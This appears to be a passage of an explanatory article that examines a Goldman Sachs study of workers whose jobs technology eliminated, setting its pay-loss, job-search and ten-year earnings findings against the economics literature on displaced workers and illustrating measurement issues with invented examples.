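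RTI = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The scores below are invented.

| Occupation | Routine | Abstract | Manual | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Office manager | 2 | 8 | 1 | −1.39 |
| Truck driver | 2 | 1 | 6 | −1.10 |

Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by their 1980 scores and classified the top third, weighted by employment, as routine-intensive. Because the scores date from the start of the period, later job losses in an occupation can't affect its classification.

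Scoring occupations by their tasks would move some workers between Goldman's groups, because the scores identify jobs that a computer of the time seemed able to do, while Goldman's rule identifies jobs that disappeared. Bank tellers, whom Autor, Levy and Murnane gave as an example of routine work, would count as exposed in the 1980s even though banks kept hiring them. Travel agents might not count as exposed, since much of their work was advising and selling, which the three economists classed as nonroutine. Longshoremen would get a high manual score, which lowers the index.

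Task scores don't distinguish jobs lost to technology from jobs lost to trade. A sewing machine operator does repetitive work and so looks exposed to automation, whether the factory bought better machines or moved to Honduras. Economists also define routine work differently. Briggs's October report counts mechanics as routine workers, according to Lichtenberg, but in Autor and Dorn's formula, the kind of manual work mechanics do lowers an occupation's score.

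Mei and Rindels evidently had some kind of task scores, because a sentence Wallace quotes from the April note describes retrained workers moving into roles with "higher abstract content", which is the vocabulary of Autor and Dorn. They may have used the scores to choose the disrupted occupations too, or only to describe the jobs that workers moved into. Other researchers have identified exposed jobs from patents or from the skills listed in job advertisements.

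### Doubts about technology's role since 1980

Some economists question the premise that technology transformed the American labor market after 1980. EPI makes this case at length, starting with the pace of occupational change. It takes each occupation's share of total employment at the start and end of a decade, adds up all the changes regardless of sign, and halves the total to avoid counting each move twice. If typists fell from 10% of jobs to 6%, programmers rose from 5% to 9%, and nothing else changed, the measure would be 4%.

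| Period | Employment that shifted between occupations |
|---|---|
| 1970–80 | 13.2% |
| 1980–90 | 9.2% |
| 1990–2000 | 9.3% |
| 2000–10 | 6.3% |
| 2010–15, as a ten-year rate | 6.1% |

EPI argues that these numbers should have risen if computers had been displacing workers on a large scale. Deming and colleagues, who are not skeptics about technology, agree on the facts. They call 1990 to 2017 the most stable period in nearly 150 years of data, though they see signs of faster change since.

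Goldman's rule selects the occupations with the steepest declines in each decade, so some will qualify however small those declines are. Because of the slowdown, an occupation on Mei and Rindels's list for the 2000s might have shrunk less than one they left off for the 1980s, unless they also set a minimum size for the decline.

EPI's second argument is that pay data fit poorly with the common theory that computers widened the gap between college graduates' pay and everyone else's by raising employers' demand for graduates. On EPI's figures, graduates earned about 35% more per hour than comparable workers without a degree in 1979, 63% more in 2000 and 67% more in 2023. Most of the increase came before 2000, and the gap has hardly changed since 2010, while computers spread through almost every workplace. EPI attributes much of the earlier rise to slower growth in the number of graduates, citing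 work by Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. It blames low pay growth for most workers on weaker unions, a minimum wage that rose more slowly than prices and long periods of high unemployment. It also notes that employment among people with only a high school education fell sharply in the United States after 2000 but rose in Germany and Britain, where employers could buy the same computers.

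On the task-based view, comparing graduates' pay with everyone else's misses much of automation's effect, because computers removed routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale. A bookkeeper with a degree could suffer while a janitor without one did not. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo sorted workers into detailed groups by traits such as education, age and sex. They attributed 50 to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay among groups that had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

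EPI does not deny that a low overall rate of occupational change can hide severe losses in a few lines of work. It cites an estimate by Autor and Anna Salomons that a 1% rise in an industry's productivity cuts employment in that industry by 0.1%, with larger gains in other industries. It also accepts that some displaced workers, particularly older ones, may never find a job as good as the one they lost. Goldman's study is about those workers, and its findings could hold even if technology explained little of the overall rise in inequality.

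If Goldman's disrupted occupations were more unionized than its stable ones, part of the 5-point gap is lost union pay. Longshoremen, typesetters and telephone operators were heavily unionized, and EPI, which emphasizes bargaining power, argues that a worker who loses a union job today has little chance of finding another. A typesetter might lose a job because of a computer and then take a large pay cut because the next employer had no union.

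## The next job: search time, starting pay and kind of work

Mei and Rindels found that technology-displaced workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and lost more than 3% of their real earnings when they started it. They argue that a key reason was that these workers tended to move into more routine occupations.

### Three versions of the 3% loss

Reporters describe the pay loss in three ways. Yahoo Finance quotes the note: technology-displaced workers "suffer real earnings losses of more than 3% upon reemployment", while workers from more stable occupations had "negligible losses". Lichtenberg writes that the first group's losses were more than 3% larger than the second group's. Sor reports a 3% pay cut in the article's opening summary and, later, a 3% cut "compared to" workers from more stable occupations.

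These versions could describe quite different outcomes. Suppose a typist and an electrician each earned $1,000 a week before losing their jobs. Under the quoted wording, the typist's new job pays a little under $970 and the electrician's pays close to $1,000. Lichtenberg's wording would also fit a typist earning $870 and an electrician earning $900. Read strictly, it would even fit $897 and $900, since a loss of $103 is 3% larger than a loss of $100. Sor's summary fits the typist earning $970 but omits the electrician.

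The quoted wording is the best evidence. HR Grapevine's *'FOBO'* prints the same sentence but follows Yahoo Finance so closely that it adds little. Wallace's CNN story is better support because it paraphrases the note separately and contrasts a loss of more than 3% with a "negligible effect" on other workers. If other displaced workers lost almost nothing, then losing 3% is nearly the same as losing 3 percentage points more than they did. Lichtenberg and Sor therefore give the right number but describe it loosely.

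Yahoo Finance and HR Grapevine also misleadingly present the finding as a warning to "tech workers". A hospital typist could count as technology-displaced, while a programmer laid off by Meta might not.

The 3% is probably a drop in hourly or weekly pay, not annual income, because one extra month without wages would by itself cut a year's income by a twelfth, or about 8%. The typist in the example loses about $4,300 from that extra month and $30 a week from the lower pay. At that rate, the pay cut would take nearly three years to cost as much as the longer search.

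### Searches that had not ended

Some displaced workers are still looking for a job when an interviewer last speaks to them. Economists call such a search censored, because only its length so far is known. In an invented example, four of five technology-displaced workers have found a job.

| Worker | Weeks of searching by the last interview | Found a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | Yes |
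| Carla | 12 | Yes |
| Dev | 16 | Yes |
| Ed | 40 | No |

The simplest calculation is the average without Ed, which is 10 weeks. Counting Ed's search as ending at the interview raises the average to 16 weeks, but that is still too low, because Ed has no job yet. If Ed finds one after 70 weeks, the true average is 22 weeks.

A researcher who doesn't know what happened to Ed can still make a better estimate than 10 or 16 weeks. Together, the five people searched for 80 weeks and found four jobs, or one job for every 20 weeks of searching. If the chance of finding work is the same every week, 20 weeks is the best estimate of the average search. But the chance often falls as a search goes on, so economists usually estimate it separately for each stage.

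Leaving out unfinished searches can reverse a comparison. Suppose five other displaced workers took 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 weeks to find jobs, an average of 12. Averaging only the completed searches would show the technology-displaced workers searching for two weeks less than this group, when they actually needed ten weeks more. If technology-displaced workers were more likely than others to still be searching, an average of completed searches would understate the extra month.

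The long follow-up in Goldman's data reduces this problem. People who are unemployed at one interview have often found a job by the next, so the interviewer can record the whole search. Most of the remaining unfinished searches are by people who lost jobs shortly before the data end, stopped answering the survey, or gave up looking. Economists can also avoid averaging search times by counting how many people are still unemployed after a fixed period. According to Lichtenberg, Mei did this in the October follow-up note, reporting the chance of still being unemployed a year after losing a job. No reporter explains how the April note treated unfinished searches.

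The one-month difference is an average, so the typical technology-displaced worker may not have searched a month longer. The average would be the same if nine workers in ten found a job as quickly as anyone else and the tenth took ten months longer.

### People with no new pay to measure

Pay on re-employment can be measured only for people who go back to work. Suppose each of the five workers in the table used to earn $1,000 a week, and the four who found jobs now earn $1,010, $990, $960 and $920. Their average is $970, a loss of 3%. Including Ed, who earns nothing, lowers the average to $776, a loss of 22%.

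The 3% refers to the jobs that people took, and the 22% to the group's current earnings from work. Neither measures what the job market was offering the whole group, which would take a third number. If the only job Ed could get paid $700, the average offer was $916, a loss of 8.4%. The workers who go back are probably those with the better offers, so their average pay overstates what the market was offering the group. There are exceptions, such as a well-paid underwriter with a good pension who retires early despite decent offers.

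Many displaced workers are missing from the pay data because they have not found new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers people who had held a job for at least three years before losing it in 2023, 2024 or 2025. In January 2026, 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women were neither working nor looking for work, and about a fifth of the whole group was still looking. Older people are the most likely to be missing from the pay data. Lichtenberg reports from the same survey that 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and over.

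These figures cover workers displaced for any reason. If technology-displaced workers were more likely to give up work than other displaced workers, Goldman's 3% understates the difference between the two groups. The comparison could still be accurate if both groups gave up work equally often and for similar reasons, even though the pay data leave out many people from each.

### How a move counts as a downgrade

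As evidence of occupational downgrading, Mei and Rindels report in a passage quoted by Yahoo Finance that technology-displaced workers were more likely to enter "more routine occupations requiring fewer analytical and interpersonal skills". They say the likely reason is that the technology that eliminated the old job also made the worker's skills less valuable to other employers. For example, a travel agent who knows airline fares and booking codes might find that few agencies are hiring and that hotels and shops have no use for that knowledge, and then take a low-paid job that needs little training.

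A researcher scores such a move by looking up the task-content scores of both occupations and subtracting the old occupation's scores from the new one's. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Occupation | Routine | Analytical | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent (before) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Cashier (after) | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Change | +3 | −3 | −3 |

The move is a downgrade on all three scores. Many moves are harder to classify. A travel agent who becomes a bookkeeper might do more analysis but deal with fewer people, so the researcher needs a rule for combining the scores. Each score also applies to a whole occupation, so a travel agent who spent all day typing in reservations gets the same interpersonal score as one who planned honeymoons with couples.

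Typists and file clerks already did very routine work, so they had little room to move into anything more routine. It therefore matters whether Mei and Rindels compared each worker's new job with the old one or with the jobs that other displaced workers found. Suppose a typist with a routine score of 9 becomes a receptionist, with a score of 6, while a laid-off engineer moves from a score of 2 to a score of 3. The typist's new job is more routine than the engineer's, even though only the engineer moved down. Comparing only the new jobs could make technology-displaced workers look downgraded when many had moved up. The word "downgrading" suggests that Mei and Rindels compared each worker's new job with the old one, but the sentences reporters quote fit either method.

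### Larger losses for people who changed occupation

*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) offers the most detailed evidence that pay losses go together with downgrading. Huckfeldt, then an economist at Cornell University, used the government's Displaced Worker Surveys from 1984 to 2018. The sample is 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and were working full-time again when interviewed. It does not single out those whose occupations technology had disrupted.

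People who changed occupation lost two to three times as much as people who found work in the same occupation. The ratio depends on how finely the researcher divides occupations, because a payroll clerk who becomes a file clerk has changed occupation on a detailed list but not on a broad one. The table gives losses in real weekly earnings for people who lost their jobs outside recessions, converted from the logarithms in Huckfeldt's results.

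| List of occupations | Share who changed occupation | Loss for those who stayed | Loss for those who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 broad groups | 46% | 5.4% | 10.7% |
| More than 300 Census occupations | 67% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| More than 300 occupations, defined the same way in every year | 65% | 3.9% | 9.9% |

Huckfeldt then ranked occupations by their average wage and separated moves down the ranking from moves up. After allowing for differences in traits such as education and experience, people who moved down lost about 17%, compared with about 5% for those who stayed and 4% for those who moved up. These estimates are for Huckfeldt's baseline group, white male college graduates with average experience. About 27% of that group moved down and 25% moved up, so a minority of workers bore much of the total loss. A recession raised the share moving down by about 3 percentage points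 and had no clear effect on the share moving up.

Huckfeldt found that about 29% of people interviewed within two years of losing a job were in lower-ranked occupations, compared with about 31% of those interviewed later. The share would have fallen with time if most workers had taken lower-paying jobs only to pay the bills until they found something better.

Huckfeldt used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1968 to 1997 to follow people for longer, and compared displaced workers with people who had not lost a job in the past ten years. Annual earnings fell at first by 42% for those who changed occupation and 21% for those who did not. A year later, those who stayed in their occupation were 6.4% behind, and after that their shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero. Those who changed occupation were still about 10% behind after ten years. Most of that loss was in hourly pay, since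 their working hours recovered much sooner.

Goldman's losses also look oddly small beside Huckfeldt's. His results from the Displaced Worker Surveys, which cover workers displaced from all kinds of occupations, give an average loss of about 8% when those who stayed in their occupation are combined with those who changed. Forsythe (2018), who studied how workers move up and down the ranking of occupations, found an average loss of 7% in hourly wages. Goldman reports a loss of little more than 3% for the technology group and a negligible one for other displaced workers. One possible explanation is that many people in Goldman's surveys were young when they lost their jobs, and young workers' pay normally rises fast enough to hide part of a loss. Any bias that understates both groups' losses equally cancels out when the groups are compared, so the gap of about 3 points between them is more reliable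 than either group's own loss.

### Whether the worse job causes the lower pay

A link between downgrading and lower pay does not prove that one causes the other. The link is partly built into Huckfeldt's results, because Huckfeldt ranks occupations by average wage and people who enter low-paying occupations tend to be paid less. Goldman's method is less circular if, as the quoted wording suggests, it defines a downgrade by tasks rather than pay.

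In Huckfeldt's figures, workers who move down lose about 12 percentage points more than those who stay. For downgrading alone to explain Goldman's 3-point gap, technology-displaced workers would have to be about 24 percentage points more likely to move down than other displaced workers, for example 51% against 27%. That would be a large difference, but a smaller one would be enough if technology-displaced workers fell further when they moved down. Reporters don't give a figure for how much more often technology-displaced workers moved down, so nobody outside Goldman can tell whether downgrading explains most of the gap or only some of it.

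Another factor may cause both the worse job and the lower pay. A long search can drain a worker's savings and push them to accept any offer, and a town with few employers offers neither good pay nor a choice of occupations. Workers who move to a lower-ranked occupation may also have been struggling before the layoff. Forsythe found that low earners were more likely than high earners to make such a move, and some of them might have fallen behind even if they had found another job in their old occupation.

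Forsythe tested whether the mix of upward and downward moves could explain displaced workers' wage losses by comparing these workers with people who had changed jobs without being displaced. If each kind of move had changed displaced workers' wages by as much as it changed the other group's, their wages would have risen by 5.5% on average, but they fell by 7%. Displaced workers therefore did much worse than other people who made the same kinds of move, so the kind of move cannot account for all of their wage loss. Any penalty that all displaced workers share cancels out when Mei and Rindels compare two displaced groups, so this result weakens Goldman's explanation less than it may seem to.

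Evidence also suggests that changing occupation can help. In *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues compared workers of the same age, sex and education who had lost jobs at the same firm. Those who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region, while those with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many changes, but slowly. That fits Huckfeldt's finding that people who moved up lost no more than those who stayed, and suggests that a displaced typist should not simply wait for another typing job.

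### Which skills lose their value

Downgrading would reduce pay if workers have skills that only some occupations reward. Economists call these skills specific human capital, unlike general skills such as reading, which are useful almost anywhere. Robinson (2018), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance, and Specific Human Capital*, measured how much the skills in the old and new occupations differed and whether the move was up or down. In the earlier example, the difference in skills is the same whether a cashier becomes a travel agent or a travel agent becomes a cashier, but the direction is opposite. Robinson found that a change of skills reduced displaced workers' earnings only when they moved to less skilled jobs.

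In *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization*, Bárány and Holzheu (2025) studied displaced workers in the United States and France whose skills differed from those most jobs require. These workers took longer to find a job, because few suitable ones existed, but earned more when they found one. Goldman's technology-displaced workers also searched longer, but they earned less. Rare skills would explain the long search but not the lower pay, so the combination fits better with Mei and Rindels's account, in which the workers' skills had lost their value.

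Huckfeldt builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of the job market. In the model, some jobs reward skill and others don't, and an unemployed person's skills can suddenly become obsolete. In Huckfeldt's example, new machinery makes a machinist's skills useless, so the machinist becomes a salesperson and later works up to a job as a manager. In this account, the loss of skill causes both the worse job and the lower pay. Moving the machinist straight into another skilled job would not restore the old wage, because the skill that earned it is no longer worth anything.

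Other economists think displaced workers lose something tied to their old employer. *The Hedgehog's Curse*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes that economists agree more about the harm from displacement than about its causes. It lists the loss of an unusually good match between a worker and a firm as one possible cause. Another is the loss of an employer that paid everyone well. Huckfeldt (2021), an earlier draft of the same paper, cites research that attributes most of displaced workers' losses in Germany to differences between employers. Similar research in Washington State, Ohio and Portugal found that such differences explained little.

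Technology could also destroy the value of skills that were useful only at one firm. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* makes this argument about older Americans who lost jobs to new technology in the 1990s. Their employers had trained them in the firm's own methods and raised their pay as they gained experience. When technology made those methods obsolete, keeping these workers was no longer profitable. They then lost more than other displaced workers, partly because they had been earning more. A bookkeeper in this position could take a large pay cut even if the next job was also in bookkeeping.

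In the October note, according to Lichtenberg, Mei wrote that workers who had spent less time in the job they lost did better, "likely because their skills were less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable". But newer workers also know fewer of the firm's own methods and have less seniority to lose, so Mei's evidence does not show which of the two kinds of skill explains the difference.

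A better test would look only at people who found work in their old occupation. If typing skills had lost their value, a typist who found another typing job should take a larger pay cut than an electrician who found another job as an electrician. If both took similar cuts, the harm would come from having to leave the occupation. No reporter describes such a comparison in the April note, although the surveys record the occupation codes and pay needed to make one. The economists Braxton and Taska examined the question more directly by measuring how employers' skill requirements had changed.

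## Earnings over the ten years after the job loss

Mei and Rindels found that over the ten years after the job loss, the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Both gaps were larger than the 3% pay cut that technology-displaced workers took in their next job. The figures imply that other displaced workers lost about 5 points of earnings growth, and workers displaced by technology lost about twice as much.

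Converting percentage points into dollars requires growth rates, which reporters do not give. Suppose three people each earn $50,000 in constant prices, and the earnings of the one who never loses a job grow by 20%.

| Worker | Growth over ten years | Earnings after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 20% | $60,000 | 1.84% |
| Other displaced | 15% | $57,500 | 1.41% |
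| Technology-displaced | 10% | $55,000 | 0.96% |

The worker displaced by technology ends up earning $5,000 a year, or 8.3%, less than the worker who was never displaced. If the growth rates were 40%, 35% and 30%, the gap would still be $5,000, but that would be only 7.1% of a $70,000 salary.

Some press accounts garble the result. Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World of Pain*, writes that displaced workers' earnings grew "at a rate nearly 10 percent slower than their peers". Taken literally, that means their earnings grew 18% while their peers' grew 20%, which would leave the displaced worker in the example only $1,000 a year behind. A reader might also take it to mean 10 percentage points less growth every year, in which case pay would fall by about 8% a year, to roughly $21,300 after ten years. The actual difference in the example is less than one percentage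 point a year.

### The starting point and the path

The size of the loss depends on whether earnings growth is measured from pay in the old job or the new one. If Mei and Rindels measured from the old job, the 5-point gap in growth between the two displaced groups already includes the 3% pay cut on re-employment, and the technology-displaced worker ends up earning 4.3% less than the other. If they measured from the new job, the 3% cut adds to that gap. The technology-displaced worker would restart at $48,500 and reach $53,350, 7.2% less than the other displaced worker's $57,500.

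Goldman Sachs probably did not use earnings in the year of the job loss as the baseline. Earnings are unusually low that year because it includes months without wages, so earnings in almost any later year look high by comparison. The displaced men in Kletzer and Fairlie's study earned a third more five years later than in the year they lost their jobs, and by that measure a layoff would seem to speed up earnings growth.

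Workers with the same earnings gap after ten years can have lost different total amounts over the decade. In the table below, the never-displaced worker's salary rises by $1,000 a year, from $50,000 to $60,000. In every case, the displaced worker earns $5,000 less than the never-displaced worker after ten years.

| How the gap opens | Gap in year 1 | Gap in year 2 | Gap in year 10 | Total lost in ten years |
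|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, by $500 a year | $500 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $27,500 |
| All at once | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Deep at first, then $5,000 from year 3 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 |

The comparison with never-displaced workers probably most resembles the last row, since studies of displaced workers usually find that earnings fall steeply and then partly recover. The comparison with other displaced workers seems closer to the first row. If growth is measured from the old salary, the gap between the two displaced groups starts at about $1,500 and widens to $2,500, which adds up to about $20,000 over ten years. The extra month of searching costs about $4,200 more.

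An earnings gap that widens after people return to work is harder to attribute to the job search. Their new occupations may offer fewer raises, or they may lose more jobs later.

### The standard equation

The equation that Mei and Rindels used is not public. With data like theirs, economists usually estimate an event study, which lines up people's earnings by the number of years before or after a job loss. For Goldman's three groups, it could look like this:

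eᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ θₖDᵏᵢₜ + Σₖ φₖ(Dᵏᵢₜ × Tᵢ) + εᵢₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| eᵢₜ | Real earnings of person i in year t |
| αᵢ | Person effect: whatever makes this person earn more or less than others in every year, such as schooling |
| γₜ | Year effect: whatever raises or lowers everyone's earnings in a given year, such as a boom |
| βXᵢₜ | The effect of traits that change over time, chiefly age |
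| Dᵏᵢₜ | 1 if person i lost a job k years before year t, otherwise 0 (k is negative for years before the job loss) |
| θₖ | The effect on earnings, k years later, of losing a job in a stable occupation |
| Tᵢ | 1 if the lost job was in a technology-disrupted occupation, otherwise 0 |
| φₖ | The extra effect, k years later, of having come from a disrupted occupation |
| εᵢₜ | Everything else, including luck and mistaken answers |

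Σₖ means the sum over every value of k, but for someone with one job loss, only one D equals 1 in any year. Ten years after a technology displacement, the equation therefore adds θ₁₀ and φ₁₀ to what the person would otherwise have earned. In the $50,000 example, each is −$2,500. Every D is 0 for workers who were never displaced, so their earnings help show how pay would have changed without a layoff.

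Apart from the φ term, this is close to the form that *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski 2017) describes as standard. The extra term also has precedents, including *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?*, a Center for Retirement Research study in which Boston College economists added a term for Black men to test whether a layoff cost them more than it cost white men.

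The person effect, αᵢ, accounts for constant differences in the level of pay. If a typist always earned $20,000 less than a manager, αᵢ absorbs the $20,000, so it isn't counted as a loss from the typist's layoff. But αᵢ can't absorb a difference in pay growth. If the manager's pay was already rising faster, the typist would have fallen further behind even without the layoff. Economists can account for this by also giving each person a separate trend, written λᵢt, though estimating these trends requires many years of earnings data per person.

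Estimates for the years before the job loss serve as a check. Several years before a layoff, displaced workers' earnings should match the equation's predictions. If they are already lower, something other than the layoff is reducing them.

The method goes back to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, a 1992 study of Pennsylvania workers by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that the *American Economic Review* published the following year. They found that workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left shrinking firms, partly because of temporary layoffs. In the last quarter before leaving, these workers earned about $1,000 less than expected. A researcher with only one year of earlier earnings would have used that depressed year as the baseline and estimated a long-run loss nearly 50% smaller. Goldman's study could underestimate losses in the same way if Mei and Rindels measured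 growth from the last year in the old job.

The equation also doesn't specify whether to include people with no earnings. If five in every 100 technology-displaced workers had stopped working by year ten, including them would lower the group's growth in the example from 10% to 4.5%. Krolikowski includes people with zero earnings. Many economists instead use the logarithm of earnings, which excludes them because zero has no logarithm.

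### People who never lose a job

The 10-point result depends on the comparison with never-displaced workers. Krolikowski, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that this comparison exaggerates the damage from a job loss, and he uses an artificial labor market to demonstrate the problem. In this market, every worker earns 10 per period and has a 15% chance of losing the job each period. Anyone who loses it earns nothing for one period and then finds another at the same pay.

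In this market, losing a job does no lasting harm. But a researcher who compares people after their first job loss with people who have not lost a job will find a permanent earnings loss of 1.5 per period, or 15%. This is because the displaced workers still face a 15% risk of losing their next job, while the comparison group includes only people who have avoided a job loss.

Krolikowski then examined the real earnings of 10,830 heads of household in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics between 1968 and 2009. About 40% of them lost a job at least once. The alternative method compares people who lost a job in a particular year with people who did not lose one that year, regardless of what happened to either group before or afterward. By both methods, the initial loss was around 30% of earlier earnings. Ten years later, the loss was about 25% compared with never-displaced workers and under 5%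 by the alternative method, whose estimates were indistinguishable from zero after the eighth year.

The alternative errs in the opposite direction because it treats a second layoff as a separate event, even if the first one led to it by leaving the worker in an insecure job with no seniority. In Krolikowski's data, the risk of another displacement was above 10% a year in the first couple of years after an initial one, compared with an average of 4.5%. Krolikowski calculates that the true loss after ten years would be about 9% if the first job loss caused all of that extra risk, and smaller if it caused only some of it.

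A rough calculation shows how much later layoffs could affect Goldman's estimate. Suppose a job loss lowers earnings by 30% in the first year, and the loss then shrinks by 5 percentage points a year until it is gone. Suppose also that 4% of displaced workers lose another job each year for unrelated reasons. In year ten, 4% of the group are down 30% from a layoff that year, another 4% are down 25% from a layoff the year before, and so on. Together, these later layoffs lower the group's average earnings by 4.2%. That is most of the 5-point loss that seems to follow an ordinary displacement, even though everyone in the example has fully recovered from the original job loss.

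Whether this is a bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. Jacobson and colleagues deliberately compared losing a job with being able to keep it indefinitely, to measure what job loss does to a career. The Cleveland Fed's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017) argues that an estimate of what a worker would gain from avoiding one layoff may be more useful to policymakers, since no policy can permanently remove the risk of layoff. Goldman's 10 points come closer to measuring the effect on a career, and are probably too high as an estimate of the effect of a single layoff.

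### The comparison with other displaced workers

The 5-point gap avoids most of this problem because both groups lost a job and Mei and Rindels did not select either for good luck afterward. Unrelated later layoffs lower average earnings in both groups by about the same amount. If technology-displaced workers are laid off again more often because their new jobs are less secure, the resulting earnings loss belongs in the estimate.

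The two groups may still have been on different paths before anyone lost a job. These invented growth rates show what could go wrong.

| Occupation | Growth for people who kept their jobs | Growth for people displaced | Cost of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-disrupted | 16% | 10% | 6 points |
| More stable | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

If four-fifths of never-displaced workers are in stable occupations, average earnings growth for all never-displaced workers is 20%, and the table reproduces both of Goldman's headline gaps. But in this table, a layoff reduces earnings growth by the same amount in both kinds of occupation. The displaced typist's growth is 5 percentage points lower than the displaced electrician's only because pay grew more slowly for all typists, including those who kept their jobs.

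Technology could well explain that slow growth, since employers who need fewer typists have little reason to give them raises. The 5 points would then still measure harm from technology, but not harm from losing a job. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar within firms. They estimated that displaced workers were losing $1,500 a quarter after five years when compared with stayers across Pennsylvania, but $1,200 when compared with coworkers who kept their jobs through the same layoffs, because those coworkers' pay had suffered too.

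Researchers could test for this by giving disrupted occupations their own year effects in the equation, which would compare displaced typists with typists who stayed. None of the press accounts mentions such a test, and its results would probably be the most useful evidence Goldman could add to what has been published.

The way employers choose whom to dismiss may bias the gap in the other direction. A firm that cuts two of its twenty electricians is likely to pick the weaker ones, while a firm that closes its typing pool dismisses good and bad typists alike. The technology group would then contain more capable workers, and the 5-point gap would understate the extra harm. This bias would be smaller if the best typists saw the closure coming and left early.

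### Why losses in Pennsylvania were larger

The losses Goldman found look modest compared with those in the best-known studies. Jacobson and colleagues and Krolikowski both report losses as a percentage of earnings before the job loss. If growth is measured from the old salary, Goldman's gap is also a percentage of those earnings, so the numbers are roughly comparable.

| Study | Displaced workers | Comparison group | Shortfall |
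|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | People from technology-disrupted occupations | Never displaced | Nearly 10 points after ten years |
| Jacobson and colleagues | People with at least six years at a firm that then made deep cuts | Stayed with the same firm through 1986 | 25% after six years |
| Krolikowski | Heads of household, first displacement | Never displaced | About 25% after ten years |
| Center for Retirement Research | Men with five years at one firm, displaced in recessions | Remained employed through the recession | 28% to 47% after ten years |

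On a $50,000 salary, the Pennsylvania figure means a loss of $12,500 a year, compared with $5,000 in the Goldman example. Length of service explains part of the difference. The displaced workers in the Pennsylvania sample had all been with their employers since at least 1974 and lost their jobs between 1980 and 1986. People who stay that long build up seniority and skills that suit one firm, and they often earn a wage that no other employer would match. Many of the people in Goldman's surveys were young when they lost their jobs and had fewer of these advantages to lose. Kletzer and Fairlie estimated a 9% loss after five years for young men in one of the same surveys, which is close to Goldman's figure.

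The definition of displacement also matters. Jacobson and colleagues' 25% figure is for people who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Among people who left other firms, earnings fell by only about half as much and recovered within three to five years. State records did not give reasons for leaving, so this second group must include people who quit for something better. But it may also include people laid off in the way Goldman counts, where one office cuts a few clerks and the rest of the business continues.

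The Center for Retirement Research's definition of displacement guarantees large initial losses. It counted men who left a long-term employer during a recession as displaced only if their change in earnings was among the worst 25 percent of that group. A man who was laid off and quickly found an equally good job would not count as displaced.

Pennsylvania was also a hard place to lose a job in the early 1980s, especially around Pittsburgh. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that losses would have been about 30% smaller if the whole state's labor market had been as strong as Philadelphia's, reducing a 25% loss to between 17% and 18%. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that workers displaced in mass layoffs in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and as much as 15% six years later. The study attributes Pennsylvania's larger losses to the unusually high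 share of its displaced workers who drew unemployment insurance, the group whose earnings fell most in both states.

The differences in the data do not all bias the comparison in the same direction. Employers report exact pay to the state, while survey respondents forget and round. But Jacobson and colleagues kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year, because they could not tell who was out of work and who had moved to another state. This removed some of the worst outcomes and made the 25% smaller than it might have been.

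Krolikowski's 25% is harder to reconcile with Goldman's result. It comes from a survey, uses a never-displaced comparison group, and does not depend on long service at one firm. Some of the difference may arise because Krolikowski included people up to 65 and because the Panel Study groups people who were fired with people who were laid off. These factors may fully explain the gap, but a reader who knows this literature would want to see Goldman's estimates for each year before relying on the 10 points.

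These figures are averages, so few workers may have had a loss close to them. Hanushek and colleagues found that a few workers with catastrophic losses drive the averages in conventional event studies, while most displaced workers recover quickly. Goldman's 10-point shortfall could arise in the same way. For example, if four in five technology-displaced workers matched the never-displaced worker's $60,000 and the fifth earned $35,000, the group's average would be $55,000.

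### Later layoffs, savings and marriage

Technology-displaced workers faced a higher risk of another spell of unemployment for the whole ten years, according to Sor. No reporter gives the size of the increase. Krolikowski's figures suggest that any displacement raises this risk for years, so the technology group's extra risk adds to an already high one. The downgrading that Mei and Rindels describe could be a cause, because a typist who moves into another routine job may be displaced by technology again.

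Repeat unemployment is also one reason technology-displaced workers' earnings fall behind those of other displaced workers. If they were 3 percentage points more likely to be out of work for six months in any given year, their average annual earnings would be about 1.5% lower for that reason alone, nearly a third of the 5-point gap. Lower pay or shorter hours while they are working would have to account for the rest.

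Some people lose jobs repeatedly for reasons that predate the first layoff, such as poor health or work in a seasonal trade. Their first layoff is evidence of this risk but did not cause it. Comparing two displaced groups reduces this problem but does not eliminate it if disrupted occupations employed more people with unsteady careers.

Mei and Rindels also looked at people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35. Lichtenberg reports that these workers built up less wealth over time, largely because they bought homes later. Even a modest loss of income can delay buying a home. A household that earns $60,000 and spends $54,000 saves $6,000 a year, ignoring taxes. If its income falls 8% to $55,000 and its spending stays the same, it saves only $1,000, which is 83% less. Building up a down payment then takes much longer, and a lender may want to see a steady job first.

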